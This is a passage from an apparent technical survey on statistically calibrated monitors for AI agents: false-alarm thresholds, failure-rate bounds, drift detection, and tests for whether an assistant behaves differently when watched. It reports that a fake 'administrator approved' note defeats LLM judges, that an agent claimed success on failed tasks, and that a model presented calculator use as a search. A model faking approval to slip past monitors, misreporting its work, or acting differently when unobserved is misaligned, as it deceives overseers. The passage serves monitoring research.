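2. On the first half, E-valuator trains one classifier for each step. From the scores so far, the classifier estimates the probability g that the run will succeed.
3. It turns this estimate into a ratio of "failing" to "successful" with Bayes' rule: (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π), where π is the share of past runs that succeeded.
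4. On the second half, it records the highest ratio that each successful run reached, and it uses these values to set a threshold.
5. During a new run, it updates the ratio after each action and raises an alarm if the ratio exceeds the threshold.

For example, suppose 70% of past runs succeeded, and the classifier now gives the current run a 40% chance of success. The ratio is 0.6/0.4 × 0.7/0.3 = 3.5.

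The correction for the overall success rate is needed even if the verifier's probabilities are accurate. In an example from Sadhuka and colleagues, a verifier gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance, and both figures are correct. Out of 100,000 runs, 495 in the first group succeed and 500 in the second. Flagging every run with a chance below 1% therefore flags 495 of the 995 successful runs, a false-alarm rate of about 50%, though an operator might expect about 1%.

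If the ratio were exact, Ville's inequality would allow a threshold of 1/α, but classifier errors can make the ratio grow too fast on successful runs. Step 4 corrects for this. A successful run triggers a false alarm exactly when its highest ratio exceeds the threshold, so to limit false alarms to 5% of successful runs, the threshold only has to be above the highest ratio in the other 95%. Since the operator has only a sample of runs, Sadhuka and colleagues choose a threshold that meets this limit with a stated confidence, such as 95%.

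This choice requires at least 59 successful runs for a 5% limit with 95% confidence. Let c be the level that 5% of all successful runs exceed. The threshold has to be at least c, and the highest value available is the maximum over the n sampled runs. That maximum is too low if all n runs stay below c, which has probability 0.95ⁿ. This probability is 5.1% for 58 runs and 4.8% for 59. With 59 runs, the threshold is the highest value in the sample, and with 93 the second highest is enough. With fewer than 59, E-valuator sets the threshold to infinity and never raises an alarm.

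The confidence level leaves some risk that the threshold is too low. To keep the total false-alarm rate, including this risk, at or below α, Sadhuka and colleagues use a limit of 0.9α and a confidence of 1 − 0.1α in their experiments. At α = 5%, these settings raise the minimum to 116 successful runs, in addition to the runs needed to train the classifiers.

They tested the method on six sets of mathematics and general-knowledge questions with three agents: Aviary and OctoTools, which call tools, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which reasoned step by step. The verifiers were either Claude Haiku 3.5 or a model trained to judge reasoning steps. None was very good, with AUCs between 0.59 and 0.70. For each test, they used 20% of the data for calibration and the rest for evaluation, and repeated this over 50 random splits.

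E-valuator stayed within its average false-alarm limit on all six datasets. The table gives the results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, at a limit of 40%.

| Method | False-alarm rate | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's raw probability, flagged below 40% | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a randomised version of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's raw score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
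| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

A 31% false-alarm rate would be far too high for most uses, and making it much lower with these verifiers would mean missing more failures. E-valuator did better than the calibrated raw score because it combined the scores across steps. It also warned earlier, after 3.2 steps on average instead of 4.3.

In the same comparison on MATH, a set of competition problems, stopping flagged runs cut token use to 84% of the original and kept 86% of the correct answers. The other methods needed more than 98% of the tokens for a similar result. Many of the monitor's alarms came right after the first reasoning step, so it may partly have been recognising hard problems instead of mistakes.

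### Is one threshold on the raw score enough?

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compared E-valuator with a much simpler monitor that raises an alarm the first time the verifier's safety score falls below a fixed threshold. They set the threshold either with conformal risk control, which keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average over possible calibration samples, or with an upper confidence bound, which keeps it within the limit for, say, 95% of samples.

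Given n successful runs and a limit ε, conformal risk control chooses the highest threshold for which (number of false alarms + 1)/(n + 1) is at most ε. With 99 runs and a limit of 5%, the threshold may cause at most four false alarms in the sample. The guarantee is weaker, so 19 runs are enough to set a threshold instead of 59.

In the first experiment, the monitors tracked two language models as they solved MATH problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. Two of the monitors were versions of E-valuator, one with a calibrated threshold and one with Ville's threshold of 1/α. The version with Ville's threshold caught the most errors at strict limits, but on Mistral it exceeded the limits of 5% and 10%. This confirms that Ville's guarantee does not hold for an estimated ratio.

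The calibrated version of E-valuator caught about as many errors as the simple monitor with a confidence bound, but the simple monitors raised their correct alarms earlier, after about half of the solution. This appears to conflict with the HotpotQA result, where a calibrated threshold on the raw score caught less than half as many failures as E-valuator and was slower. The verifier may explain part of the difference. Schirmer and colleagues used one trained to judge steps in mathematics, and combining scores adds little if a single low score identifies an error. They also measured delay only on failures that a monitor caught, which favours a monitor that catches only the obvious ones.

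Their other experiments support the view that the verifier matters more than the statistics. On FineHarm, a dataset of harmful model outputs, the monitors caught nearly all of them with a verifier trained for this task. On conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave, a general safety classifier, Llama Guard, caught fewer than 80%. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the mathematics verifier with Mistral's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no extra computation to obtain, the share of errors caught at a false-alarm limit of 30% fell from over 90% to about 50%.

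### Predicting whether a temporal property will hold

Similar calibration can turn some "undecided" verdicts into predictions. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) does this for signal temporal logic (STL), which applies temporal operators with time windows to measured quantities. A model predicts how the run will continue, and conformal prediction uses past runs to calculate how far off such predictions tend to be.

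Suppose the assistant must keep an account above €100 for the next 24 hours. Each morning, a model forecasts the lowest balance of the day. On 95 of the last 99 days, the actual lowest balance was no more than €40 below the forecast. Conformal prediction then gives at least a 95% chance that the same will be true today, if today is comparable with those days. The monitor can therefore predict that the property will hold if the forecast is €150, but it stays undecided if the forecast is €120.

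The 95% is a rate over all comparable days, so accuracy can be lower on the days when the monitor predicts "satisfied". If it predicts "satisfied" on only one day in ten, the errors, which may occur on up to 5% of all days, could all fall on those days, and half of those predictions would be wrong. The prediction covers only the 24-hour window, because nobody can compare a forecast for an endless run with its outcome. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) extends this kind of prediction to systems whose behaviour may differ somewhat from the calibration data.

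### Why few false alarms can still mean many misses

The threshold is calibrated on successful runs, and the share of failing runs that cross it then depends only on the failing runs' scores. If the scores of successful and failing runs overlap heavily, no threshold can keep both false alarms and missed failures rare. The total variation distance sets the same kind of limit for known chains.

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati et al., 2026) reports both rates for an agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent attempted 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work, and failed 71. It claimed success in 64 of those failures, so its own reports were of little use as a warning. CURA uses signals such as the number of tokens, unexpected changes on the screen, and phrases like "going in circles". It keeps a running total of the evidence of trouble and resets it to zero whenever it would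 become negative, a method known as CUSUM. A long good start therefore doesn't delay the alarm, whereas it would with a plain likelihood ratio.

A CUSUM total would eventually cross any threshold on an endless run of ordinary random fluctuations, so Ville's inequality does not apply. But these runs stop after at most 100 steps, and Kumar and colleagues calibrate the threshold on complete successful runs, so they need no examples of failure. They start with a very high threshold and lower it gradually, using an exact binomial test at each value to check whether the data are strong enough to conclude that the false-alarm rate is within the limit. They keep the last value that passes.

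With the false-alarm rate limited to 10%, CURA's actual rate was 6.6%. It caught 42.3% of failures, half of those at least 31 steps before the run ended. At these rates, the 361 tasks would produce about 30 correct alarms and 19 false ones. Quick failures that left few signs of difficulty were especially hard to catch. A monitor that only counted tokens caught 34% of failures at the same limit, so much of the available evidence was that failing runs are longer.

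Gao found a more extreme example with a monitor that classifies a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing text. A small agent worked on AgentDojo tasks with attackers' instructions in the tool results, and the monitor predicted whether the agent would carry out those instructions. Each case consisted of ten attempts, and a single alarm on a safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the case. The monitor ranked attempts well, with an AUC of 0.922, but at the threshold for a 5% false-alarm limit, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

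These two results are compatible because the threshold needed to meet a strict limit on false alarms, unlike AUC, depends only on the highest-scoring safe cases. Suppose most unsafe attempts score around 0.8 and most safe cases around 0.3, but 6% of safe cases reach 0.9. The AUC is high, but a 5% limit on false alarms forces the threshold up to 0.9, so the monitor misses most unsafe attempts.

### Limiting misses instead

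An operator who worries more about missed failures than false alarms can swap the two hypotheses. Sadhuka and colleagues point out that the same techniques then limit misses, although Schirmer and colleagues state that E-valuator can limit only false alarms. After the swap, the process measures evidence that the run is succeeding. The monitor clears a run when the process reaches the threshold of 20, which happens in at most 5% of failing runs. It has to treat every other run as a possible failure by the time the run ends.

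In the example with suspicious calls, each ordinary call multiplies the evidence for success by 9/7, so clearing a run takes at least 12 calls. If a successful run has only ten calls, the monitor always raises a false alarm. Schirmer and colleagues observed a similar problem when they calibrated their single threshold on failing runs. The miss rate stayed within the limit, but when the limit was strict, the false-alarm rate was high, especially for the stronger model.

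Ray applies conformal risk control to a judge that scores each action an agent proposes. The goal is for the gate to let a violation through in at most a fraction δ of episodes. The chance of this happening in an episode is at most the sum of the chances at each step, so for episodes of at most H steps, Ray sets the miss rate for each violation at δ/H.

To set the threshold, the operator needs n examples of violations. The gate sorts their scores from lowest to highest, takes the one in position (n + 1) × δ/H, rounded down, and blocks every action that scores at least as high. If the position rounds down to zero, the gate blocks every action, which meets the target but makes the assistant useless.

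Dividing the risk over many steps makes this outcome likely when examples are scarce. At δ = 5%, a single-step episode requires at least 19 violations, and a 20-step episode requires at least 399. Ray also describes a version that calibrates on whole episodes, which removes the division by H, so 19 episodes are enough for the same target. These episodes have to resemble the ones in which the operator will use the gate, including in their share of violations. If none of the 19 contains a violation, this version may permit everything, because it limits how often episodes go wrong rather than the share of violations that the gate misses.

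Ray tested single-step certificates for the 23 judges on the AgentDojo instructions, which include 35 attacker goals. Each split used half of these goals, 17 or 18 violations, for calibration. At a 5% target, the threshold's position is (18 or 19) × 0.05, which rounds down to zero, so every judge's threshold blocked everything. Even a perfect judge would have had the same result, because there were too few examples.

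At a 10% target the position becomes 1, so the threshold is the lowest violation score in the sample. One attack that looks harmless can then lower the threshold to the scores of many ordinary requests. With Google's Gemma-2-9B as the judge, the gate missed only 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the users' own tasks. At a 20% target the observed miss rate was 13.8%, but the confidence interval extended to 26.4%, so the true miss rate may have been above the target.

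A better judge for the task can make a certificate practical. On a separate set of 60 tool calls, also with a 10% target, a judge with 3 billion parameters blocked 58% of acceptable actions, while one with 7 billion blocked 3%.

### What the guarantees assume

All the calibrated limits assume that new runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs, with the same mix of tasks and the same agent, tools and judge. The limits also apply only to the average over those runs. If 80% of the assistant's successful runs involve email and 20% involve payments, a 5% overall false-alarm rate could mean 1% on email and 21% on payments. To limit the rate for payments separately, the operator needs enough successful payment runs to calibrate a separate threshold.

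If the assistant retries a failed task up to ten times, a 5% limit on the error rate for each run doesn't limit the rate for the whole task to 5%. Ten checks within one run also don't count as ten independent calibration examples. One of Gao's experiments had only 23 independent examples of acceptable behaviour. Even a 10% limit with 95% confidence requires 29, so the monitor could not set a valid threshold, although its AUC was 0.874.

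A change in the data can push the false alarm rate above its limit without any visible sign. In Gao's AgentDojo experiment, two monitors with thresholds set for a 10% limit raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of the test cases. Kumar and colleagues state that CURA needs recalibration when the distribution changes. Successful runs may receive higher risk scores after such a change, so the old threshold no longer guarantees a limit on how many of them will cross it.

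Attackers can cause the change deliberately. Ray added to each of the 35 attacker goals a short text claiming that an administrator had approved the request. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, this raised the miss rate of 8 of the 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. Gemma-2-9B's miss rate rose from 23% to 80%. If an attacker can raise the miss rate for a single violation by at most η, Ray's certificate still holds with a limit of δ + H × η. But with H = 20 steps, an increase of one percentage point raises a 5% limit to 25%. The experiment does not establish a maximum for η.

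An e-process with exact probabilities needs no calibration runs, but its limit on false alarms no longer holds if the description of healthy behaviour is wrong. This happened in the earlier example, where a harmless update changed how often the assistant used tool B.

Even when all the assumptions hold, an alarm is only a prediction. It means the scores so far resemble those of failing runs, but the run may still recover. The run so far need not be a bad prefix in the classical sense, so the verdict on the property can still be "undecided" when the alarm comes.

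The event an alarm predicts also depends on how the operator labelled the calibration runs. CURA counts a run as a failure if the agent didn't fully complete the task, so an assistant that finishes its task and also emails a medical record to a stranger would count as a success. To calibrate an alarm for the rule on personal data, the operator would have to label past runs by whether they leaked personal data. For "every payment is eventually confirmed", the operator would have to wait until the run ends or a deadline passes before labelling it.

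## What can be learned only from many runs?

The seventh requirement allows at most 1% of the assistant's tasks to fail. If each run is one task, no single run can violate it, because an agent that meets the requirement still fails occasionally. Even knowing every possible run wouldn't be enough to tell whether an agent meets it, since two agents can produce the same set of trajectories while one fails 0.5% of the time and the other 5%. The requirement is a property of the agent's distribution over runs, so a monitor has to count failures across many runs.

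### What a failure rate refers to

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines failure probability relative to a distribution of tasks and a definition of failure, so the same model's failure probability can change with either one. Suppose the assistant fails 0.5% of email tasks and 4% of payment tasks. Its overall failure rate is 0.85% if a tenth of its tasks are payments, which meets the requirement, but rises to about 1.4% if a quarter are payments, which does not.

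An operator could instead limit the share of tasks that fail in a given month. A monitor can check this exactly by counting, but the result depends partly on luck. With 1,000 tasks a month, an agent whose failure probability is exactly 1% would exceed a 1% limit in about 42% of months.

### Estimates from repeated runs

Aceto and colleagues describe how to estimate the probability that a black-box system satisfies a property. The property must have a sound and complete monitor, so that every run gets a correct verdict after finitely many events. The operator runs the system n times, resets it after each run, and divides the number of "satisfied" verdicts by n. This is compatible with their equivalence theorem because each verdict still comes from an ordinary monitor, and the probability comes from counting them.

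For the assistant, a reset means returning the mailbox, the account balances and any memory of earlier tasks to their starting state. Without a reset, one run can affect the next, and the runs no longer come from the same distribution.

Two monitors can bound the probability of a property that has no complete monitor. Suppose a run is acceptable if it begins with a report, or if it begins with a login and then contains infinitely many inbox checks. One monitor accepts only runs that begin with a report, so it never accepts a violation. The other accepts every run that begins with a report or a login, so it never misses an acceptable run. If 30% of runs begin with a report and 50% with a login, the property's probability is between 30% and 80%. Observing more runs makes these two figures more accurate but doesn't bring them closer together.

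### Confidence sequences

Three failures in 200 runs give an estimated failure rate of 1.5%, but the true rate could easily be below 1%. An ordinary 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty but, like a p-value, assumes that the sample size was chosen in advance. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) points out that teams instead watch a dashboard and release the agent when the number looks good enough.

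A confidence sequence solves this problem. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a sequence of confidence intervals that is valid over an unbounded time horizon. At the 95% level, there is at least a 95% chance that every interval in the sequence contains the true rate. A monitor can therefore output "violated" once an interval lies entirely above 1%, "satisfied" once one lies entirely below it, and "undecided" until then. The chance that it ever gives a wrong verdict is at most 5%.

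*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple construction. It divides the total error probability δ among the sample sizes, with δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²) for the interval after n runs. These shares add up to δ. The interval extends on each side of the observed rate by

√(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)).

With δ = 5%, this is 9.5 percentage points after 1,000 runs, compared with 4.3 for an interval that is valid only at that sample size. Showing that a failure rate is below 1% would take about 140,000 runs, even if none failed. The formula requires so many runs because it allows for outcomes as variable as fair coin tosses, while rare failures vary much less. Howard and colleagues also derive intervals that use the observed variance and are much narrower when failures are rare.

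### Testing "at most 1%" against 5%

An e-process can test the 1% limit directly. Suppose the operator wants to detect an agent that fails 5% of the time. Each failure multiplies the evidence by 0.05/0.01 = 5, and each success multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. With a 5% limit on false alarms, the threshold is 20. Two failures in the first five runs bring the evidence to 25 × 0.96³, or about 22, which triggers an alarm. Three failures are enough if they occur within the first 47 runs, and four are enough if they occur within the first 87.

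For an agent that fails 5% of the time, the logarithm of the evidence grows by an average of 0.041 per run. Dividing ln 20 by this figure gives an estimate of roughly 73 runs before the alarm. The alarm actually takes closer to 90 runs on average, because the failure that triggers it usually pushes the evidence well past the threshold.

The false-alarm limit holds for every failure rate up to 1%, but the test isn't guaranteed to detect every rate above 1%. Between 1% and about 2.5%, the evidence shrinks on average, so the test may never raise an alarm. To detect more of these rates, the operator can average this e-process with others designed for rates such as 2%, but this slows detection at 5%.

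To show that the agent meets the requirement, the operator has to test the opposite hypothesis, that the failure rate is 1% or more. The absence of an alarm isn't enough. If the test is designed for an agent that fails 0.2% of the time, each success multiplies the evidence by 0.998/0.99 and each failure multiplies it by 0.2. The evidence reaches 20 after 373 runs without a failure, and each failure adds about 200 runs. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.2% passes after about 620 runs on average.

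Both tests require each run's chance of failure to stay within the limit, given the outcomes of earlier runs. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* stresses that an overall rate within the limit isn't enough if outcomes depend on each other. Suppose tasks come in batches of ten that all succeed or all fail, for example because they use the same server, and 1% of batches fail. The overall failure rate is 1%, but one failed batch among the first 32 triggers the alarm for "more than 1%", so the chance of a false alarm is at least 27%. Counting each batch as one run avoids this.

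### The limit for rare harms

Some failures are so serious that even a rate of one in a million is too high. If a harm has probability p in each run, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% confidence upper bound on p of about 3/n. For example, *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports 604 cases without a failure, which gives an upper bound of about 0.5%.

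| Highest acceptable probability of harm | Runs needed with no harm |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 3 billion |

Showing that an agent causes harm in fewer than one in a million runs takes 3 million runs if none are harmful, and about 4.7 million if one is. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies learned control policies, notes that the number of runs needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the maximum allowed. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), checking the results continuously increases the number of runs needed by only a small factor.

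Proof can replace much of this testing. The same paper combines sampling with symbolic reasoning, which is used to prove that failures can occur only in some region of the inputs. Suppose an operator can prove that the assistant can cause a certain harm only in tasks involving a new payee, and one task in 1,000 is of this kind. To keep the overall probability of harm below one in a million, the probability within those tasks has to be below one in 1,000. About 3,000 harmless runs drawn from those tasks are then enough.

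A count of failures also doesn't show whether testers have seen every kind of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the "missing mass", the probability that the next session contains a kind of failure that hasn't yet appeared in testing. Its method tests randomly drawn inputs, updates a betting process after each one, and uses that process to compute an upper bound that holds at every point during testing. The bound helps developers who can fix known failures and want to know how much remains undiscovered.

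All these bounds assume that the tests resemble real use. They may not hold when an attacker picks the inputs, because those inputs aren't drawn from the test distribution. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that certificates for multi-step tasks depend on assumptions that audits do not test, and that changing these assumptions can substantially change the certified limits.

### Making rare behaviour more common

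Testers can estimate how often a rare behaviour occurs from far fewer samples if they make it more frequent and then correct for the change. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply this method, importance sampling, to a language model's response to a fixed request. They shift the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, sample responses from that version, and weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

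Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful response 10% of the time, and each such response is 1,000 times less probable under the original model. About 50 of 500 samples from the unsafe version are harmful, and each counts as 0.001. The estimated rate of harmful responses from the original model is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original model directly 500 times would produce no harmful response about 95% of the time.

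Angell and colleagues showed why single samples are misleading by sending 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave a harmful response to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most probable next word. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. Importance sampling gave matching estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling.

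Small changes in wording had large effects. For one request, paraphrasing raised the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would respond harmfully from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the rate in actual use. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which most companies that build on a commercial model don't have, and it relies on a fallible judge to recognise harm.

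*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates the probability of a rare behaviour using only the model's responses. Its system, RareTrap, keeps the model's output deterministic and varies the prompt. It generates random prompts with the help of a second model, selects those that produce the most extreme responses, and searches for similar prompts that produce more extreme ones. It repeats the selection and search until it reaches the target behaviour. If three rounds each keep the top 10% and the target then occurs in 20% of the samples, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

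RareTrap used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models write extremely long responses. The experiments covered ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The estimates varied considerably when the artificial distribution of prompts changed. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are for comparing models and do not estimate how common the behaviour is in use.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) also concentrates sampling where failures are likely, using mathematics problems whose numbers can vary. All three methods work best if the tester can find where failures are likely. Ordinary adversarial testing searches for these areas too, but finding one failure does not show how probable it is, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out.

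### Forecasts from real conversations

Developers can estimate how often a new model will misbehave in actual use by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next response. A language model then checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study used about 1.3 million conversations across several models.

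Across all the releases the researchers studied, the method's typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least that factor, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts cover only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On those categories, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the rates in use, and the method did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

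The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the error appears to have come from differences between the replay and the real environment. Such differences are a particular concern for the email-and-payments assistant because its behaviour depends heavily on what its tools return. Replaying its actions with real tools could also send real money.

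OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replacing an agent's tools with a language model that imitates their results. When this simulator could consult the original files and earlier tool results, simulated coding runs passed for real ones 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean they were indistinguishable. The method still can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so the limit for rare harms remains.

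### Has the agent changed between runs?

Counts from different months can be combined only if the agent stayed the same, and the provider may change the underlying model without notice. Like the monitor for single runs, the failure-rate test reacts slowly to a change after many successful runs. After 1,000 successes, the 1%-against-5% test needs 28 failures in a row to raise an alarm, unless the operator spreads the initial stake over several starting times.

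A more direct approach is to send the model the same prompts regularly and compare its responses. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, built a system that works as follows:

1. It sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and converts the responses into vectors of numbers. This is the baseline fingerprint.
2. Every few hours it takes a new fingerprint and measures its distance from the baseline.
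3. It repeatedly shuffles the responses between the two fingerprints and calculates how often chance alone produces a distance at least as large.
4. It combines the results over time using e-values, the single-step counterparts of e-processes, and reports a change when the evidence passes a threshold. The latest fingerprint then becomes the baseline.

In controlled tests, the system detected a different model, a new version, different serving software and lower numerical precision at the next fingerprint. A small change in temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, took 18 fingerprints to detect. Every comparison uses the same baseline, so an unrepresentative baseline can make many later results misleading in the same way, and the rule for combining results has to account for this.

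The researchers also monitored the model Kimi-K2 at several providers in November 2025. Almost every fingerprint from one provider triggered a change event, while the endpoint run by the model's developer showed no change.

Other methods need far less data. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tests whether the model's parameters have changed. It uses prompts for which two or more next words are almost equally likely, so even a slight change can alter the output. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) compares the probabilities that some providers return with each word. This method separated changed from unchanged models with an AUC of 0.915, using 28 input tokens and 20 output tokens per test, while a method based on benchmark questions reached 0.878 with about 210,000 input tokens. The paper concludes that undisclosed changes are pervasive.

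After a detected change, the old failure count may no longer apply, but the assistant doesn't necessarily fail more often. The failure rate can also change while the model stays the same, because users and attackers change. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within one model's period of use than between that model and the next, although updates to the instructions may explain part of this variation.

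### Long-run averages from one stream

An always-on assistant may never reset, which leaves its operator with one long stream of tasks. The operator may want to know what share will fail in the long run. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, show that no monitor can estimate that share without assumptions. Suppose every task succeeds up to some point and every later task fails. Until the failures start, the monitor can't distinguish this stream, whose long-run failure rate is 100%, from one in which no task ever fails.

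Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, identify assumptions that make such averages possible to estimate. One of their examples is a bank that decides on loan applications from two groups. After each decision, the monitor outputs an interval for the difference between the groups' long-run approval rates. The same method works for a failure rate. It assumes that the stream comes from a hidden Markov chain with these features:

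- It can get from any state to any other, and the average time to return to a state is finite.
- It doesn't return to its states in a fixed cycle.
- It starts in its stationary distribution, meaning that the probability of being in each state stays the same over time. This is a reasonable approximation if the system has already been running for a long time.
- The designer knows an upper limit on its mixing time, which is roughly how many steps the chain needs to forget where it started.

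The mixing time matters because successive outcomes can be similar. Cano and colleagues describe a process that tosses one of two coins and rarely switches between them. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. The long-run share of heads is 50%, but a monitor that treated the tosses as independent would confidently report a bias after watching one coin for a while.

Henzinger and colleagues' monitor avoids this by using wider intervals. For a simple failure rate, they are 3√τ times as wide as for independent tasks, where τ is an upper bound on the mixing time. Estimating the rate to within one percentage point at a single moment, with 95% confidence, takes about 18,400 tasks if they are independent and about 1.7 million if τ is 10. The paper also gives still wider intervals that form a confidence sequence. If the monitor can observe the chain's states, it needs fewer assumptions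 and its estimates are more accurate.

Averages over many runs can also hide differences between them. In another example from Henzinger and colleagues, the process picks one of the two coins at the start and tosses it forever. The average over all runs is 50% heads, but each run averages either 90% or 10%. If an assistant fails 2% of tasks for half its users and none for the others, it meets a 1% limit on average but breaks it for half the users. The operator has to decide whether the requirement applies to the average or to each user.

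### Properties that compare runs

The eighth requirement, that the assistant would act the same if nobody were watching, is about how two runs compare. So is the rule that a secret must not influence what the assistant publishes. If the secret is the user's bank balance, seeing the assistant write "the meeting is at three" doesn't show whether it would have written something else had the balance been different.

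Clarkson and Schneider called such requirements hyperproperties. A property is a set of trajectories. A hyperproperty is a set of such sets, and a system satisfies it if the set of all trajectories the system can produce is one of them. The logic HyperLTL expresses many hyperproperties by adding "for every run" and "for some run" to linear temporal logic. In HyperLTL, the rule about secrets is that the published outputs of any two runs must match at least until their non-secret inputs differ.

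In 2016, Agrawal and Bonakdarpour extended monitorability to this logic. The monitor now has a finite set of prefixes, which can grow when a run continues or a new run begins. A hyperproperty is monitorable if every such set can grow into one that settles the verdict. For a deterministic assistant, two runs with the same non-secret inputs but different secrets and outputs show a violation of the secrecy rule, and no later run can change that verdict. The verdict stays undecided however many runs match, because the next secret might change the output.

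This rule is a 2-safety property because two prefixes are enough to show any violation. Agrawal and Bonakdarpour gave an algorithm for monitoring k-safety properties, where k prefixes are enough. Much like the monitor for "no send after revoke", it rewrites the formula as events arrive, but it does so across several runs.

Rules that combine "for every run" with "for some run" are harder to check. For example, a weaker secrecy rule requires every run to have a matching run with a different secret and the same outputs, so an observer can't be sure of the secret. A run with no match doesn't disprove the rule, because a match may still appear, and matches for every run so far don't prove it, because the next run may lack one. In general, no finite set of observations from a black box can show whether such a rule holds.

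Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues showed that whether a property can be monitored depends on how the runs arrive. They considered a fixed number of parallel runs, sequential runs up to a known maximum, and sequential runs without limit. Deciding whether a HyperLTL formula is monitorable is PSPACE-complete in the first two cases. In the third, it is still PSPACE-complete for formulas that use only "for every run" or only "for some run", but no program can decide it for all formulas. Knowing the maximum helps in the same way as seeing a run end. After exactly 100 finished test runs, a monitor can check whether each one has a partner among the other 99, but the result doesn't cover runs outside the test.

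Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues proposed gray-box monitoring for rules that require some run to exist. Their monitor observes some runs and uses a program-analysis tool to reason about runs that haven't occurred. They applied it to data minimality, the rule that a program should not collect more detail than it needs. For any two different values of one input, some choice of the other inputs must make the outputs differ. If the tool proves that no such choice exists for two observed values, the monitor reports a violation. The tool may fail to find an answer, so their definition of monitorability also includes computability. No comparable tool can yet prove what a large language model would do in every run, so this method suits the ordinary software around the model better than the model itself.

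### Watched and unwatched runs

If the assistant asks for confirmation in a watched run but not in an unwatched one, the difference may be due to chance, because its outputs are sampled randomly. The eighth requirement therefore has to compare probabilities. Requiring the probabilities to be exactly equal would be too strict, because any sentence in the prompt about monitoring will slightly change a language model's output probabilities. A testable version of the requirement names a behaviour and the largest acceptable difference in how often it occurs in watched and unwatched runs.

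Suppose the operator restores the same mailbox and assigns the same task twice, once with a notice that a person will review the assistant's actions and once without, and checks whether the assistant sends an email without asking. If the notice makes no difference and the assistant does this in only one run of a pair, it is equally likely to be either run. An e-process can multiply the evidence by 1.5 when it happens only without the notice, multiply it by 0.5 when it happens only with the notice, and leave it unchanged for all other pairs. Starting from 1, the evidence rises above 20 after eight increases with no decrease in between. If the true rates are 6% without the notice and 2% with it, the test takes between 277 and 315 pairs on average.

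The operator might also not know which behaviour to look for. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) gives a language model about 20 pairs of responses from two models and asks it to describe a difference. A blinded test on new responses then checks whether the description distinguishes the two models. Testing on new responses is essential because anyone who looks through enough pairs will find differences due to chance. The operator could use the same method to compare runs of one assistant with and without signs of monitoring.

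If the test finds a difference, it shows that the notice affects the assistant's behaviour. If it finds none, it only limits how large the difference can be. After 3,000 pairs in which neither run shows the behaviour, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that the two rates differ by at most about 0.1 percentage points. This conclusion applies only to the behaviour, tasks and notice tested.

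The test also doesn't cover what the assistant does when nobody is watching, because the operator has to record the "unwatched" runs to compare them. The test can vary only the signs of monitoring that the assistant sees. Replayed conversations help because they contain few such signs. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost 100% of traditional tests. These figures suggest that the model can't easily tell replays from real use, but they don't show that it would behave the same if it found a sign of monitoring that the researchers had overlooked.

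## What changes when the monitor can block actions?

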